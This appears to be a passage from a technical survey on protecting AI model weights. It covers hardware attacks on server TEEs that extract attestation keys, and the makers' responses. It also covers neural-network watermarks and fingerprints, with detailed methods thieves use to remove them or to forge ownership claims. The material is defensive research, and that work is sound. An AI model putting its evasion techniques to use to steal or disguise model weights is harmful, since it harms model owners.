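Server TEEs encrypt the data they write to the memory chips, so a person who taps the connection should see only noise. However, the encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. If an address holds 0, then 1, then 0 again, an observer sees the first pattern return and knows that the value has too. An observer who records the patterns of known values can use them to identify unknown ones. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) links this weakness to the move from personal computers to servers. Intel's earlier design for personal computers did not encrypt deterministically, but it supported only 512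 megabytes of protected memory, and Intel wanted to support a terabyte.

All three attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot:

| Attack | Equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Second-hand parts for under $1,000 | The key that signs attestations for Intel's SGX, on servers with older DDR4 memory |
| Battering RAM | A module costing less than €50 | Reading and writing inside SGX-protected memory |
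| TEE.fail | Second-hand parts for under $1,000 | Attestation keys for SGX and TDX from fully updated machines with current DDR5 memory, and signing keys from a virtual machine under AMD's SEV-SNP |

Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* and KU Leuven, where some of the Battering RAM researchers work, both stress that the attacker needs physical access to the server. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel. This is a small obstacle for a thief who owns the machine.

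WireTap and TEE.fail only observe memory traffic, while Battering RAM interferes with it by making two addresses point to the same memory location. The attacker can then reach protected data through an unprotected address.

Listening works best on data with few possible values, such as the table entries that a signing program looks up. One encrypted block holds 16 bytes, or 16 weights in a common compressed format, and these have far too many possible combinations to list in a dictionary. A thief would therefore probably go after the attestation key, which lets its holder "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware", as the WireTap researchers told The Hacker News (2025).

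With such a key, a thief could make an ordinary computer look like a TEE running the approved loader, and a key server that accepted the claim would send it the model key. None of the three teams reports stealing a model this way, but Chuang and colleagues demonstrated most of the steps. They ran AI workloads without protection while presenting valid-looking attestations, including an NVIDIA one from a different computer.

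### How the makers replied

Intel and AMD both say that these attacks are outside the scope of their products' protections. Intel (2025) did not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public register of vulnerabilities, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) did not change that position. Intel also says that an integrity-checking mode in its newer server processors can help against attacks like Battering RAM. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations.

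*TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that fixing the weakness requires changes to the encryption hardware inside the processor, not just a software update. Until the hardware changes, the owner has to make sure that the server is in a guarded building. Ordinary attestation doesn't show this, because it identifies the chip and the software but not the location. A key server that accepts any genuine Intel chip would accept one that the thief had bought and taken home.

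*Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes that the cloud provider sign a second statement, from a separate security chip, to show that the machine is in its data centre. In *TEE Anchor*, an organisation similarly vouches for its machines. Chuang and colleagues also suggest a stricter rule, under which the key server accepts only individually listed processors known to be in safe places. These measures suit a laboratory that rents servers from a large cloud company, but they don't help an owner who installs a model on a customer's premises, because the person to guard against controls the building.

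*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) describes BadFuse, an attack that needs no interposer and works on AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors, code-named Milan. The attacker runs code on outdated firmware in AMD's security processor and extracts the root seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys. Attestation reports from these chips therefore can't be trusted to show that the firmware is up to date. Physical security gives less protection here because an intruder might do all of this remotely, but a model's owner can refuse to release keys to that generation of chip.

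### When a small secret leaks, and when a model key leaks

NNSplitter's secret is under a kilobyte, and a 256-bit model key is 32 bytes. A thief who already holds the protected file and gets its secret or key has the full working model, and the owner can't take it back. A new key protects only future versions. Someone could also copy an encrypted file today and keep it for years in case its key leaks.

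On phones, a thief needs to break only one TEE under both approaches. Even if the owner gives every phone its own model key, the decrypted weights are the same on all of them.

In a data centre, a stolen attestation key could unlock every model whose key server trusts the chip it came from. Stealing NNSplitter's secret exposes only one network, though an owner who delivered that secret to devices by remote attestation would face the same risk. The remedy is to keep the list of trusted chips short and log every key release, so that a request from an unexpected machine stands out.

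Whole-model encryption also puts more software inside the TEE. NNSplitter needs a short program that subtracts a few hundred errors, whereas a confidential virtual machine can contain an entire operating system, which has many more places for bugs. But a split scheme also loses its secret if the TEE fails, and Collapse defeated NNSplitter's kind of mask while the TEE was working correctly. Encrypting the whole model is the better choice when the hardware can run all of it.

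### What laboratories and official bodies advise

RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights defines five security levels. The top two, SL4 and SL5, are for models that state-sponsored thieves might target. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing (computation inside attested TEEs) at both levels once it is available. The report also requires that the TEE protect against physical attacks, that it generate and store the keys for the weights itself, and that its code be audited and signed. Intel and AMD disclaim protection against interposers, so their server processors alone do not meet the requirement on physical attacks.

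Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, published with the Pattern Labs design, calls the technology one component of the company's effort to protect its model weights. Anthropic was working on a system in which a small trusted loader decrypts the weights and runs only programs that several engineers have reviewed. It described the work as early research and did not commit to a product. Not all AI chips fully support confidential computing, and sharing encrypted memory with them was not yet well established, so the company said it would rely on its cloud providers for physical security in the meantime. It was also considering a limit on how much data can leave a server that holds decrypted weights, which could help even after a break-in because a large model's weights take up far more space than its answers.

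The *Confidential Computing Primer* from the AI developer Cohere describes Model Vault Encrypted, a commercial product that runs Cohere's models on confidential virtual machines. The forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* gives a probability of about 70% that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch similar services by mid-2027.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a safety and security chapter that the European Commission says is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. The Commission says following the code is one way for them to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, providers that follow the code should keep a register of the devices that hold unreleased weights, prevent unauthorised copying, and protect the weights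 in transport, at rest and in temporary storage. Ordinary encryption protects weights in transport and on disk, but a server running the model also has to hold decrypted weights in memory, where TEEs are designed to protect them.

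## Watermarks placed in a network

An owner who expects some copies to leak despite any defence can also watermark the network to help prove later where a copy came from.

### Marks in a model and marks in its output

People also use the word "watermark" for a mark in the text or pictures that a model produces. A company that runs a chatbot can follow a secret rule that slightly favours certain words, and anyone who knows the rule can test whether a passage came from that chatbot. A watermark in a network instead shows that the network is a copy of another. The chatbot company applies its rule when it picks each word from the network's output, so a thief who runs the stolen weights with ordinary software gets unmarked text.

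Watermarks in a network come in two types. A white-box watermark is in the weights or in the values that pass between layers, so the owner needs the suspect's model file to check it. A black-box watermark is in the network's answers, so the owner can check it by querying the suspect's online service.

### Bits written into the weights

In 2017, Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, published what they believed was the first watermark for neural networks. It hides a string of bits in one convolutional layer. A thief can reorder the layer's filters without changing the network's answers, so the owner first averages all the filters into one list of M numbers, w. The owner's secret is a matrix X of random numbers, with one row for each bit and M columns. To read bit j, the owner multiplies row j by w and looks at the sign:

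bⱼ = 1 if Σᵢ Xⱼᵢwᵢ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

To write the bits, the owner adds a second term to the training loss:

E = E₀ + λE_R, where E_R = −Σⱼ [bⱼ log yⱼ + (1 − bⱼ) log(1 − yⱼ)].

E₀ is the ordinary loss, and yⱼ is the sum for bit j, mapped to the range from 0 to 1. The extra term is small when every yⱼ is close to the bit the owner wants. Training therefore pushes the weights towards values that classify images well and give the sums the right signs. λ, which sets the importance of the mark, was 0.01 in the main tests.

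Suppose w is (0.2, −0.1, 0.3) and the first row of X is (1, 2, −1). The sum is 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.3, so the bit is 0. If the owner wants a 1, the extra term pushes w in the direction of the row. Adding a tenth of the row gives (0.3, 0.1, 0.2), so the sum becomes 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.3 and the bit becomes 1.

Uchida and colleagues hid a 256-bit watermark in a layer whose filters had 576 weights each. The network got 7.97% of CIFAR-10 test images wrong, compared with 8.04% for the same network without a mark. When they wrote the mark into a finished network without training on the images, the error had risen to 10.57% by the time every bit was right.

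All 256 bits of the mark were still correct after fine-tuning, and also after the researchers deleted the smallest 65% of the layer's weights. With 80% deleted, 2 bits were wrong.

Deliberate attacks worked better. When the researchers wrote a second 256-bit mark into the same layer, it changed 30.9% of the original bits. In a layer whose filters had 2,304 weights, the second mark changed only 0.4%, because there was more room for both marks. *RIGA* (2019), which proposes a white-box mark that is harder to detect, cites Wang and Kerschbaum, who later showed that overwriting easily removes the 2017 mark.

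### Wrong answers to secret images

*Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) describes a mark that can be checked without the suspect's file. The researchers collected 100 abstract images, called triggers, and assigned each one a class at random, such as "automobile". During training, they added two triggers to each batch of 100 ordinary images, and the network memorised the triggers' labels while learning its real task.

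To test a suspect network F, the owner counts the matches

s = Σᵢ [F(tᵢ) = ℓᵢ],

where tᵢ is a trigger, ℓᵢ is its secret label, and the bracket is 1 if they agree and 0 if not. Adi and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-18 with and without the mark:

| Images | Accuracy without the mark | Accuracy with the mark | Triggers matched without the mark | Triggers matched with the mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
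| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 93.42% | 93.81% | 7 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 74.01% | 73.67% | 1 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 66.64% | 66.51% | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The researchers then fine-tuned the marked networks on as much data, and for as long, as in the original training. The mark lasted better in networks that had learned the triggers from the start than in those that had learned them afterwards. When they added a second set of triggers to a marked network, as a thief might do to claim it, further fine-tuning removed much of the second set and left the original intact.

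Retraining for a different task damaged the watermark more. A network trained on CIFAR-10 still matched 72 triggers after retraining on another set of photographs, and an ImageNet network matched 24 after retraining on CIFAR-10. To get these figures, the researchers had to put back the original output layer, which the retraining had replaced. An owner would need the suspect's weights to do this, so they could no longer check the watermark through queries alone.

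### The probability of an accidental match

Suppose an owner finds a service that sorts images into ten classes, sends it the 100 triggers and gets the secret label for 40 of them. The owner chose each label at random, so whatever an unrelated network answers, its answer agrees with the label one time in ten. The probability of k or more matches is therefore

P(s ≥ k) = Σₘ C(100, m) × 0.1ᵐ × 0.9¹⁰⁰⁻ᵐ, for m from k to 100,

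where C(100, m) is the number of ways to choose m triggers out of 100. An unrelated network should match about 10, and the 7 in the table is a typical result.

For m = 40, the term is 1.37 × 10²⁸ × 10⁻⁴⁰ × 0.0018, or about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵. Each later term is less than a sixth of the one before, so the total is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, well below 1 in 10 trillion. A thief could erase more than half of the triggers and still leave overwhelming evidence.

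The calculation holds however the suspect network works, provided the owner drew the labels at random before seeing that network. Otherwise, an accuser could run any 100 images through the network, record its answers and present them as the secret labels, and the network would get a perfect score.

The mark in the weights has the same weakness. A false claimant can draw each row of X at random and flip the signs of any row that gives the wrong bit. The claimant can then extract any chosen message from any network, using a matrix whose entries still look random.

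Adi and colleagues therefore have the owner publish a cryptographic commitment to the triggers and labels on a time-stamped public board. The commitment hides them from everyone else and prevents the owner from changing them later. An accuser could prepare many commitments and reveal only the one with the most matches, but even a million of them would raise the chance of 40 matches to only about 3 in a billion.

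Opening the commitment in a dispute reveals the triggers, and a thief can then train the network to forget them. The owner can plant several sets of triggers and reveal one at a time. Adi and colleagues also outline a zero-knowledge proof that would let the owner convince a checker, without revealing all the triggers, that the network gives the committed answers, but they had no efficient version of it.

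### Claims that pass the timestamp check

A timestamped commitment to the triggers proves when the accuser chose them, but not that the choice was random. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used this gap to claim ownership of networks that nobody had stolen.

A dishonest accuser can use adversarial examples as watermark triggers, because an image altered to fool one network often fools others trained on similar data. The accuser trains a few networks, adjusts 100 images until all of those networks give the same wrong answers, and publishes a commitment to the images and the wrong labels. When a competitor later trains a network, it tends to make the same mistakes, and the accuser reveals the committed images and labels.

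Liu and colleagues compared the forgeries with a strict threshold, the lowest score among networks that they had actually copied from a marked original. These are the results for the trigger scheme of Adi and colleagues:

| Independent network | Forged triggers matched | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier with a different architecture and different training images | 94.3% | 48.0% |
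| Ten-class ImageNet classifier with a different architecture and different training images | 72.6% | 32.0% |
| Amazon's Rekognition service, on face attributes | 68.4% | 59.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the test gave much stronger evidence of copying for the innocent network than for some real copies. With a threshold halfway between real copies and unrelated networks, the forgeries succeeded against this scheme and five others on all three sets of images. Making the triggers took less than 20 minutes on one GPU, not counting the time to train the accuser's networks.

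The chance calculation fails here because the labels are not independent of the images. On CIFAR-10, an unrelated network matches a forged trigger about 94% of the time, rather than the 10% expected by chance. Adi and colleagues had argued that nobody could prepare such a claim in advance, but their proof uses a network's average error rate, which does not account for images chosen because networks misclassify them.

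The simplest remedy is for a judge to choose the triggers and labels and give them to the owner before training. The judge could also draw only the labels, which would restore the one-in-ten chance whatever images the accuser supplied. Computing the labels from the images with a public formula would not help, because an accuser could alter an image slightly until the formula gave the label they wanted.

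However, owners would then have to involve a judge every time they trained a model, even though few would ever have a dispute. Liu and colleagues suggest a check that can wait until a dispute arises. The judge trains several independent networks and rejects any claim whose triggers would also identify those networks as stolen. An accuser who could submit unlimited claims might learn to pass this check, so the judge would have to limit the number of claims or charge for them. *FIT-Print* (2025) reports that false claims also succeed against methods that recognise a model by its existing behaviour instead of a planted mark.

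### Adding neurons that do nothing

Someone who has copied a watermarked network wants to remove the watermark without losing accuracy. In *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation*, Yan, Pan and colleagues (2023) removed watermarks by adding dummy neurons, which change the network's structure but not its outputs.

One of their methods splits a neuron into several. Suppose a neuron outputs 2 and passes it on through a weight of 0.6, so the next layer receives 1.2. The thief replaces it with two neurons that have the same incoming weights, so each also outputs 2. If their outgoing weights are 0.9 and −0.3, the next layer still receives 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2. In a ReLU network, the thief can then multiply one neuron's incoming weights by 4 and divide its outgoing weight by 4, so that the two no longer look alike. Finally, the thief shuffles the neurons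 within the layer.

This breaks the procedure for reading the mark. A layer with 3 × 3 filters and 64 inputs has 576 weights in each filter, and the owner's secret matrix has 576 columns. If the thief adds three dummy neurons to the previous layer, each filter has 603 weights and the owner can no longer multiply them by the matrix. Yan and colleagues allowed the owner to discard the neurons with the smallest weights until the sizes matched again, but adding fewer than 5% extra neurons still destroyed the mark in most tests.

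The attack worked on nine white-box schemes, including the 2017 design and two that use passport layers. It needed no training, data or knowledge of the mark, and left every network's performance unchanged. It would not affect the triggers of Adi and colleagues, because the network still gives the same answer to every image.

An owner can undo the attack, but Yan and colleagues found that recovering the mark requires comparison with the original marked network, which most owners would have kept. But an owner who can line up the two sets of weights neuron by neuron hardly needs a watermark, because millions of matching weights are better evidence than a 256-bit watermark. The owner would still have to prove who had the weights first, and a time-stamped commitment to the original file would do that.

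### Eleven schemes against a common set of attacks

Designers of watermarks usually test them against a few attacks they choose themselves. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) ran the same large collection of attacks against eleven watermarking schemes for image classifiers. They counted an attack as successful if it removed the watermark without lowering the model's accuracy by more than five percentage points.

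None of the eleven schemes withstood every attack. No single attack removed every mark, but combinations of attacks did. A thief could remove any of the marks and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy on CIFAR-10, and at most three on ImageNet.

The 2017 mark withstood all the general methods of altering a network's weights, so Lukas and colleagues designed an attack specifically for it. It subtracts a multiple of the average filter from every filter, adds a little noise and then fine-tunes the network to repair the damage. Subtracting 1.5 times the average leaves an average of −0.5 times the original. In the earlier example, w changes from (0.3, 0.1, 0.2) to (−0.15, −0.05, −0.1), so the sum becomes −0.15 and the bit changes back to 0. The thief does not need to know X, because reversing the sign of the average filter reverses every bit.

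On CIFAR-10, removing the trigger mark of Adi and colleagues took almost no computing time, although the mark had survived its designers' fine-tuning tests. One effective method was to blur each image before passing it to the network. Blurring did not work on ImageNet, where the thief had to change the network or train a new one.

The result is stronger than it looks because the test favoured the owner. Lukas and colleagues set each threshold so that an unmarked network would pass by accident 5% of the time, which for the trigger mark on CIFAR-10 meant 16 matches out of 100. A court would probably want closer to 40, and a thief can get the number of matches below 40 sooner than below 16.

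However, thieves who altered the network had a third of the training images, far more than the 1% or so that thieves have in most tests of active defences. A thief with 1% might find it harder to remove the marks without losing accuracy.

### What happens to a mark in a surrogate model

A thief can avoid the marked weights by training a new network on the victim model's answers, which is called distillation. *RIGA* points out that a white-box mark with no effect on accuracy can't survive distillation. The thief's network learns only from the answers, and the mark does not change them.

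Triggers affect the victim model's answers only to images that the thief has no reason to send. The new network learns from the victim model's answers to ordinary photographs, so its training data doesn't include the abstract images with their odd labels.

Lukas and colleagues found that this was the most effective way to remove marks in general. The best version was transfer learning, which starts from a network trained for another task instead of from random weights. It removed nearly all the marks and took about 40% of the original training time on CIFAR-10 and 25% on ImageNet. The thief needed about 5,000 unlabelled images for CIFAR-10 and at least 500,000 for ImageNet.

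Some schemes are designed to prevent this. One, by Jia and colleagues, trains the network to process triggers and ordinary images with the same internal features, so that a surrogate model which learns the task also learns the watermark. It withstood plain retraining but not transfer learning. Another, DAWN, gives wrong answers to a small, secretly chosen share of customers' queries, so a customer who trains a network on the answers also trains it on the mistakes. A thief can defeat this by sending several cropped or flipped versions of each image and averaging the answers. DAWN also leaves the network itself unmarked, so it provides no evidence against someone who copies the file.

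A thief who already has a working copy of the weights would need a reason to train a surrogate model. If the owner can check for marks only by sending queries, the thief may be able to avoid detection by blurring the inputs or fine-tuning the model. Training a surrogate makes more sense for a customer who has never had the weights, and most watermarks help least in that case.

### Marks for language models with open weights

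Companies increasingly publish the weights of their language models, and the user of such a model controls how it picks each word. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) notes that this rules out most methods of marking text, because they depend on the provider's software. The mark has to be in the weights, so that the model produces marked text when run with ordinary software. It must also survive legitimate changes, since users routinely fine-tune open models and quantise them (store the weights less precisely to save memory).

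This combines the two kinds of watermark, because text from a copied model would carry the mark wherever the copy ran. But if anyone may download the model, the text shows only which model produced it, not whether the user broke the licence.

An easy way to add the mark is to add a fixed number to each word's score in the model's last layer, favouring some words over others. *OpenMarkX* (2025) points out that many open models have no such numbers, so a user can easily spot and delete the added ones. Its method trains the model together with the rule for detecting the mark. During training, it also simulates a change to the weights that would otherwise erase the mark, so that the model learns to keep it.

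*OpenStamp* (2026) builds the mark into the main weights of the last layer, which turn the model's internal values into scores for each word. Its mark was easier to detect than those of earlier methods and held up better against paraphrasing and fine-tuning, without making the text worse. The paper leaves a detection test with statistical guarantees to future work, so an owner could find the mark but could not yet give a probability like the one that 40 matching triggers provide.

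*Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (2022) proves that a watermark survives any change to the weights up to a certain size. This is different from a guarantee against false accusations. The proof does not cover a surrogate model trained from random starting weights, because such a model shares none of the original's weights.

### AttestLLM: a watermark as an entry check

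*AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a watermark to control which language model may run on a device. It is meant to protect manufacturers that sell phones or other gadgets with a built-in model. A reseller might replace that model with an unauthorised one, which could perform badly or behave unsafely under the manufacturer's name.

The manufacturer hides about 20 bits in each layer. For layer i, training minimises

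|Pᵢ(Mᵢ′(Aᵢ₋₁)) − Bᵢ| + α‖Mᵢ′ − Mᵢ‖²,

where Mᵢ and Mᵢ′ are the layer before and after marking, Aᵢ₋₁ is a stored input to the layer, Bᵢ is the bits, and Pᵢ is a secret matrix that reads the bits from the layer's output. The second term keeps the marked layer close to the original. Layers that are more sensitive to changes receive fewer bits. A second round of adjustments after quantisation repairs any bits that the rounding has damaged.

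The model runs outside the device's TEE, which holds the secret matrices and stored inputs in encrypted form. After every 100 tokens, the TEE picks a few layers at random, copies them into protected memory, runs them on the stored inputs and reads the bits. If any bit is wrong, the device stops the model.

In tests on six models with 1 to 15 billion weights, every layer of the marked models passed. Unmarked versions got between 56% and 81% of the bits right, but none of their layers passed completely. The checks made the models 8% to 9% slower on average, whereas running the models entirely inside the TEE made them about 470% to 630% slower.

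An attacker who changes only a few layers may escape a check. If t of the model's n layers are fake and the TEE examines k of them in each of r rounds, the probability of escaping every time is

[C(n − t, k) / C(n, k)]ʳ.

If 4 of a model's 36 layers are fake, a check of 4 layers misses all the fakes 61% of the time. A reply of 1,000 tokens triggers ten checks, and the probability that they all miss is 0.7%. With only one fake layer, the device would still catch the attacker during the first such reply about 69% of the time.

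AttestLLM's mark should break under fine-tuning, whereas an ownership mark should survive it. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned all the layers of a marked Llama3-8B, every layer failed the check. The TEE might do the same job much more simply by storing a cryptographic hash of each layer and comparing it with the hash of the copy it receives, which would detect any change without training a mark. Zhang and colleagues compare AttestLLM only with running the whole model in the TEE, so the advantage of a watermark over a hash is unclear.

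They also assume that the device's operating system is trustworthy and reports any change to the memory that holds the model. That assumption may be reasonable against a reseller who swaps one model for another, but not against a device owner who has taken over the operating system. The check also does not prevent theft, because the weights sit in ordinary memory and a copy runs normally on any computer that does not perform the check.

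## Fingerprints that identify a copied language model

People who publish a language model's weights usually attach a licence, which may forbid commercial use or restrict what others build from the model. Someone who ignores the licence can fine-tune the model and present the result as original work. A fingerprint is a trait that lets the owner recognise a model derived from theirs. Some owners add one before release by training the model on secret questions and answers. Others look for natural similarities between two models' weights or activations (the values a network computes between its layers).

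### Secret questions and answers

Planted fingerprints work like the trigger images that Adi and colleagues trained into classifiers, except that the triggers are text. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, fingerprinted eleven models. The version that works through an online service has these steps:

1. Make up ten secret messages from random scraps of classical Chinese, Japanese names of Pokémon and arbitrary tokens.
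2. Turn each message into a request to decrypt it, with a hint that it is a "FINGERPRINT message". The answer is always ハリネズミ, Japanese for "hedgehog".
3. Fine-tune the model on the ten requests and about fifty ordinary ones, which keep it from degenerating into nonsense.
4. Release the model. Later, send the ten requests to a suspect model and count the hedgehogs.

The training takes under a minute on one GPU for a model with 13 billion weights. The answers also need to survive when somebody else fine-tunes the model. With a terser format for the requests, only 32% to 44% of the answers survived in ten of the eleven models. Xu and colleagues tested the chat-like format above on four models with three sets of fine-tuning data. Every answer survived in eleven of the twelve cases, and 75% survived in the other.

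None of the fine-tuned models gave the secret answer to ordinary prompts. Prompts that resembled the secret ones produced the answer in up to 35.7% of attempts, depending on the model and the data, so a thief who guesses the format may be able to find it.

Later tests by other researchers were less favourable. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) tried several methods on 48 modified descendants of six model families. Instructional fingerprints succeeded 52.1% of the time. Chain & Hash, which plants a random word as the answer to an unusual question, succeeded 58.3% of the time. In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025), fine-tuning on conversations erased the instructional fingerprints completely in two models and left 40% in a third. Both papers propose rival methods, so their researchers had a reason to present the older ones unfavourably,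 but both report that ordinary fine-tuning often removes these fingerprints.

Ten pairs are also few if the owner has to check more than once, since each check reveals a pair to whoever runs the suspect model. A scheme from 2025 aims to plant thousands. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) explains how it keeps so many pairs from damaging the model. The owner asks the model an ordinary question and picks an answer that makes sense but that the model considers unlikely. Learning such an answer changes the model less than learning gibberish would, but the model also remembers it less firmly. In the three-model test just described, fine-tuning erased all the fingerprints of this type.

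### Comparing weights

An owner who planted no fingerprint can compare their model's weights with those of a suspected copy, but the distance between them does not reliably show whether one model descends from the other. Xu and colleagues measured the distance of other models from Llama 2 7B. Three unrelated models were between 115 and 145 units away, and eleven descendants were between 0.7 and 189 units away. Llemma, a descendant with long further training in mathematics, was further from Llama 2 7B than any of the unrelated models.

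The direction of a model's weight vector is a more reliable fingerprint. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *HuRef*, joined all of a model's weights into one long vector and compared the directions of two models' vectors by cosine similarity. Ten descendants of LLaMA-7B scored at least 0.9958 against it, while four models that other teams had trained from scratch with the same architecture scored no more than 0.0151.

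A thief can defeat this simple version by reordering the neurons. HuRef therefore multiplies successive weight matrices together, so that any reordering cancels out. Suppose an input reaches two neurons through weights of 1 and 2, and they pass their results on through weights of 3 and 4. The product is 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11. If the thief swaps the neurons, the product becomes 2 × 4 + 1 × 3, which is still 11. Scores computed from these products were at least 0.9135 for the ten descendants and at most 0.0316 for the four unrelated models.

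That is a very wide gap, though four unrelated models are too few to give a false-alarm rate. Zeng and colleagues also tried to turn a descendant away from its parent's direction during fine-tuning. When the similarity had fallen to 0.97, the descendant's average score on eight standard tests had dropped from 62.54% to 40.25%. A better method might do less damage.

Publishing the products would reveal details of a private model, such as the width of its layers. HuRef converts them into a picture of a dog instead, and models with a common origin should get similar dogs. In slides on the later version of the work, Zeng, Wang and colleagues report that 72 people each answered 51 questions about such pictures and got 94.74% right. An error rate of about one in twenty is far too high for an accusation of theft. The researchers also acknowledge that the picture generator sometimes draws similar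 dogs for unrelated models.

The similarity between a parent model and its descendants also helps thieves, because attacks such as ArrowRevelio can use it to identify the public parent of a disguised model.

### Comparing activations

Very long further training can change the weights a great deal while leaving the model's internal picture of its input much the same. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *REEF*, compare activations for that reason:

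1. Put the same 200 questions to both models.
2. Record the activations of one layer for each question. This gives a table for each model, with a row for each question and a column for each neuron.
3. Subtract each column's average from its entries.
4. Calculate the centred kernel alignment (CKA) of the two tables, X and Y:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1.

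Suppose each model has one neuron, and the owner's model gives −2, −1 and 3 on three questions. A disguised copy that doubles every value gives −4, −2 and 6, so its CKA with the owner's model is 28² / (14 × 56) = 1. An unrelated model that gives 2, −2 and 0 has a CKA of (−2)² / (14 × 8), or about 0.04.

In effect, CKA measures whether the two models find the same questions alike. The order and number of the neurons make no difference, so the method also works on a copy from which the thief has deleted some. Against Llama-2-7B, descendants averaged 0.9585 and unrelated models 0.2361. Zhang and colleagues also applied HuRef's matrix products to descendants with increasing amounts of further training:

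| Descendant of Llama-2-7B | Further training (tokens) | HuRef's products | REEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-1.5 | 370 million | 0.9949 | 0.9985 |
| WizardMath | 1.8 billion | 0.9994 | 0.9979 |
| Chinese-Llama-2 | 13 billion | 0.4996 | 0.9974 |
| Code Llama | 500 billion | 0.2550 | 0.9947 |
| Llemma | 700 billion | 0.2257 | 0.9962 |

Zhang and colleagues treat HuRef scores below 0.5 as failures. That threshold seems harsh, because Llemma's score of 0.2257 is about seven times the highest score that Zeng and colleagues found for an unrelated model. With a lower threshold, HuRef might have detected Llemma. In the 48-model comparison, where each method only had to choose the right base model, HuRef and REEF were both right every time.

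REEF also gives ambiguous results. FuseLLM, a model that learned from the combined predictions of three others, scored 0.9996 against Llama-2-7B but 0.67 and 0.62 against the other two. Zhang and colleagues count the two lower scores as correct identifications, but an owner who set the threshold at 0.8 would have missed both.

Identifying a model's exact parent is harder than identifying its family. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested REEF on 22 suspect models, with a list of possible parents that included close relatives. REEF ranked the true parent first for 15 suspects and among the top three for 21. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) gives an exact probability that two independently trained models would be as similar as the pair being tested, which neither HuRef nor REEF does. But its test can't distinguish a model's descendant from its sibling, so it can't rule out that two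 companies legally fine-tuned the same public model.

### When the thief runs the model

When fine-tuning removes a planted fingerprint, it does so by accident. Nasery and colleagues considered a thief who tries to remove it deliberately. The thief has the weights, sells access to the model online and knows how the fingerprinting scheme works, but doesn't know the owner's secret questions. The thief can also change how the software picks each word from the model's probabilities.

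If a scheme plants a fixed answer, the thief can stop the model from giving its most likely answer. If the secret answer were "Paris", the thief's software would skip the most likely first word. The next most likely might be "paris" or "Par", so a stronger version blocks similar words too. The model might still reach the word later, in a sentence such as "The capital of France is Paris", so the strongest version drafts several answers, finds the word that keeps turning up and suppresses it.

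A model gives unusually high probabilities to the words of an answer it has memorised, so the thief can hide the fingerprint by blocking only words with suspiciously high probabilities. Blocking likely words in every answer would make the model worse for paying customers. An owner could train the fingerprint less firmly to make it harder to detect, but ordinary fine-tuning would then erase it more easily.

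Instructional fingerprints have an extra weakness. In the version that Nasery and colleagues attacked, the owner prevents false alarms by also training the model to apologise that a message is random when its code is not one of the secret ones. When the thief's software blocks the first word of the secret answer, the next most likely word is often "I", and the model continues with the apology instead of the secret answer.

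Other schemes don't change the model but search for strange strings of characters that happen to make it give a particular answer. A thief can recognise these by how improbable they look to a small language model, using the average

−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where xᵢ is the i-th of the question's n tokens and p is the probability the small model gives it after the earlier ones. Ordinary questions score low and the strange strings score high. For one such scheme, this separated 128 fingerprints almost perfectly from real users' questions. The thief refuses to answer anything above a threshold, and customers hardly notice.

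Nasery and colleagues attacked ten schemes. Their success rate is the share of secret questions that no longer identified the model:

| Scheme | What the owner looks for | Success rate in the study's summary | Success rate with a more lenient check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional fingerprinting | One fixed answer to coded messages | 100% | 100% |
| Chain & Hash | A random word | 100% | 95% |
| Perinucleus (the scheme for planting thousands) | A sensible but unlikely word | 100% | 100% |
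| Implicit fingerprints | A longer, natural-sounding answer | 100% | 100% |
| FPEdit | A short planted phrase | 100% | About 90% |
| EditMF | An invented fact | 94% | About 95% on one model, 70% on another |
| ProFLingo, RoFL and MergePrint | The answer to a strange string | 100% | 100% |
| Domain-specific watermark | A statistical pattern in answers on one subject | 65% | Not tested |

The attacks usually reduce the model's performance on four standard tests by less than 10%. The paper's abstract describes all ten schemes as completely bypassed, which overstates the results for EditMF and the watermark, since both fall short of 100%.

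An attack that disables 95% of a model's fingerprints can still leave enough to identify it. With 128 Chain & Hash fingerprints, about six would still work. EditMF teaches the model invented facts, such as the name of the hero of a novel that doesn't exist. If a suspect model still named the right hero for five of sixteen such novels, it would be very hard to explain innocently. The owner would fail to identify the copy only if the test required every fingerprint to work, as the one by Xu and colleagues does.

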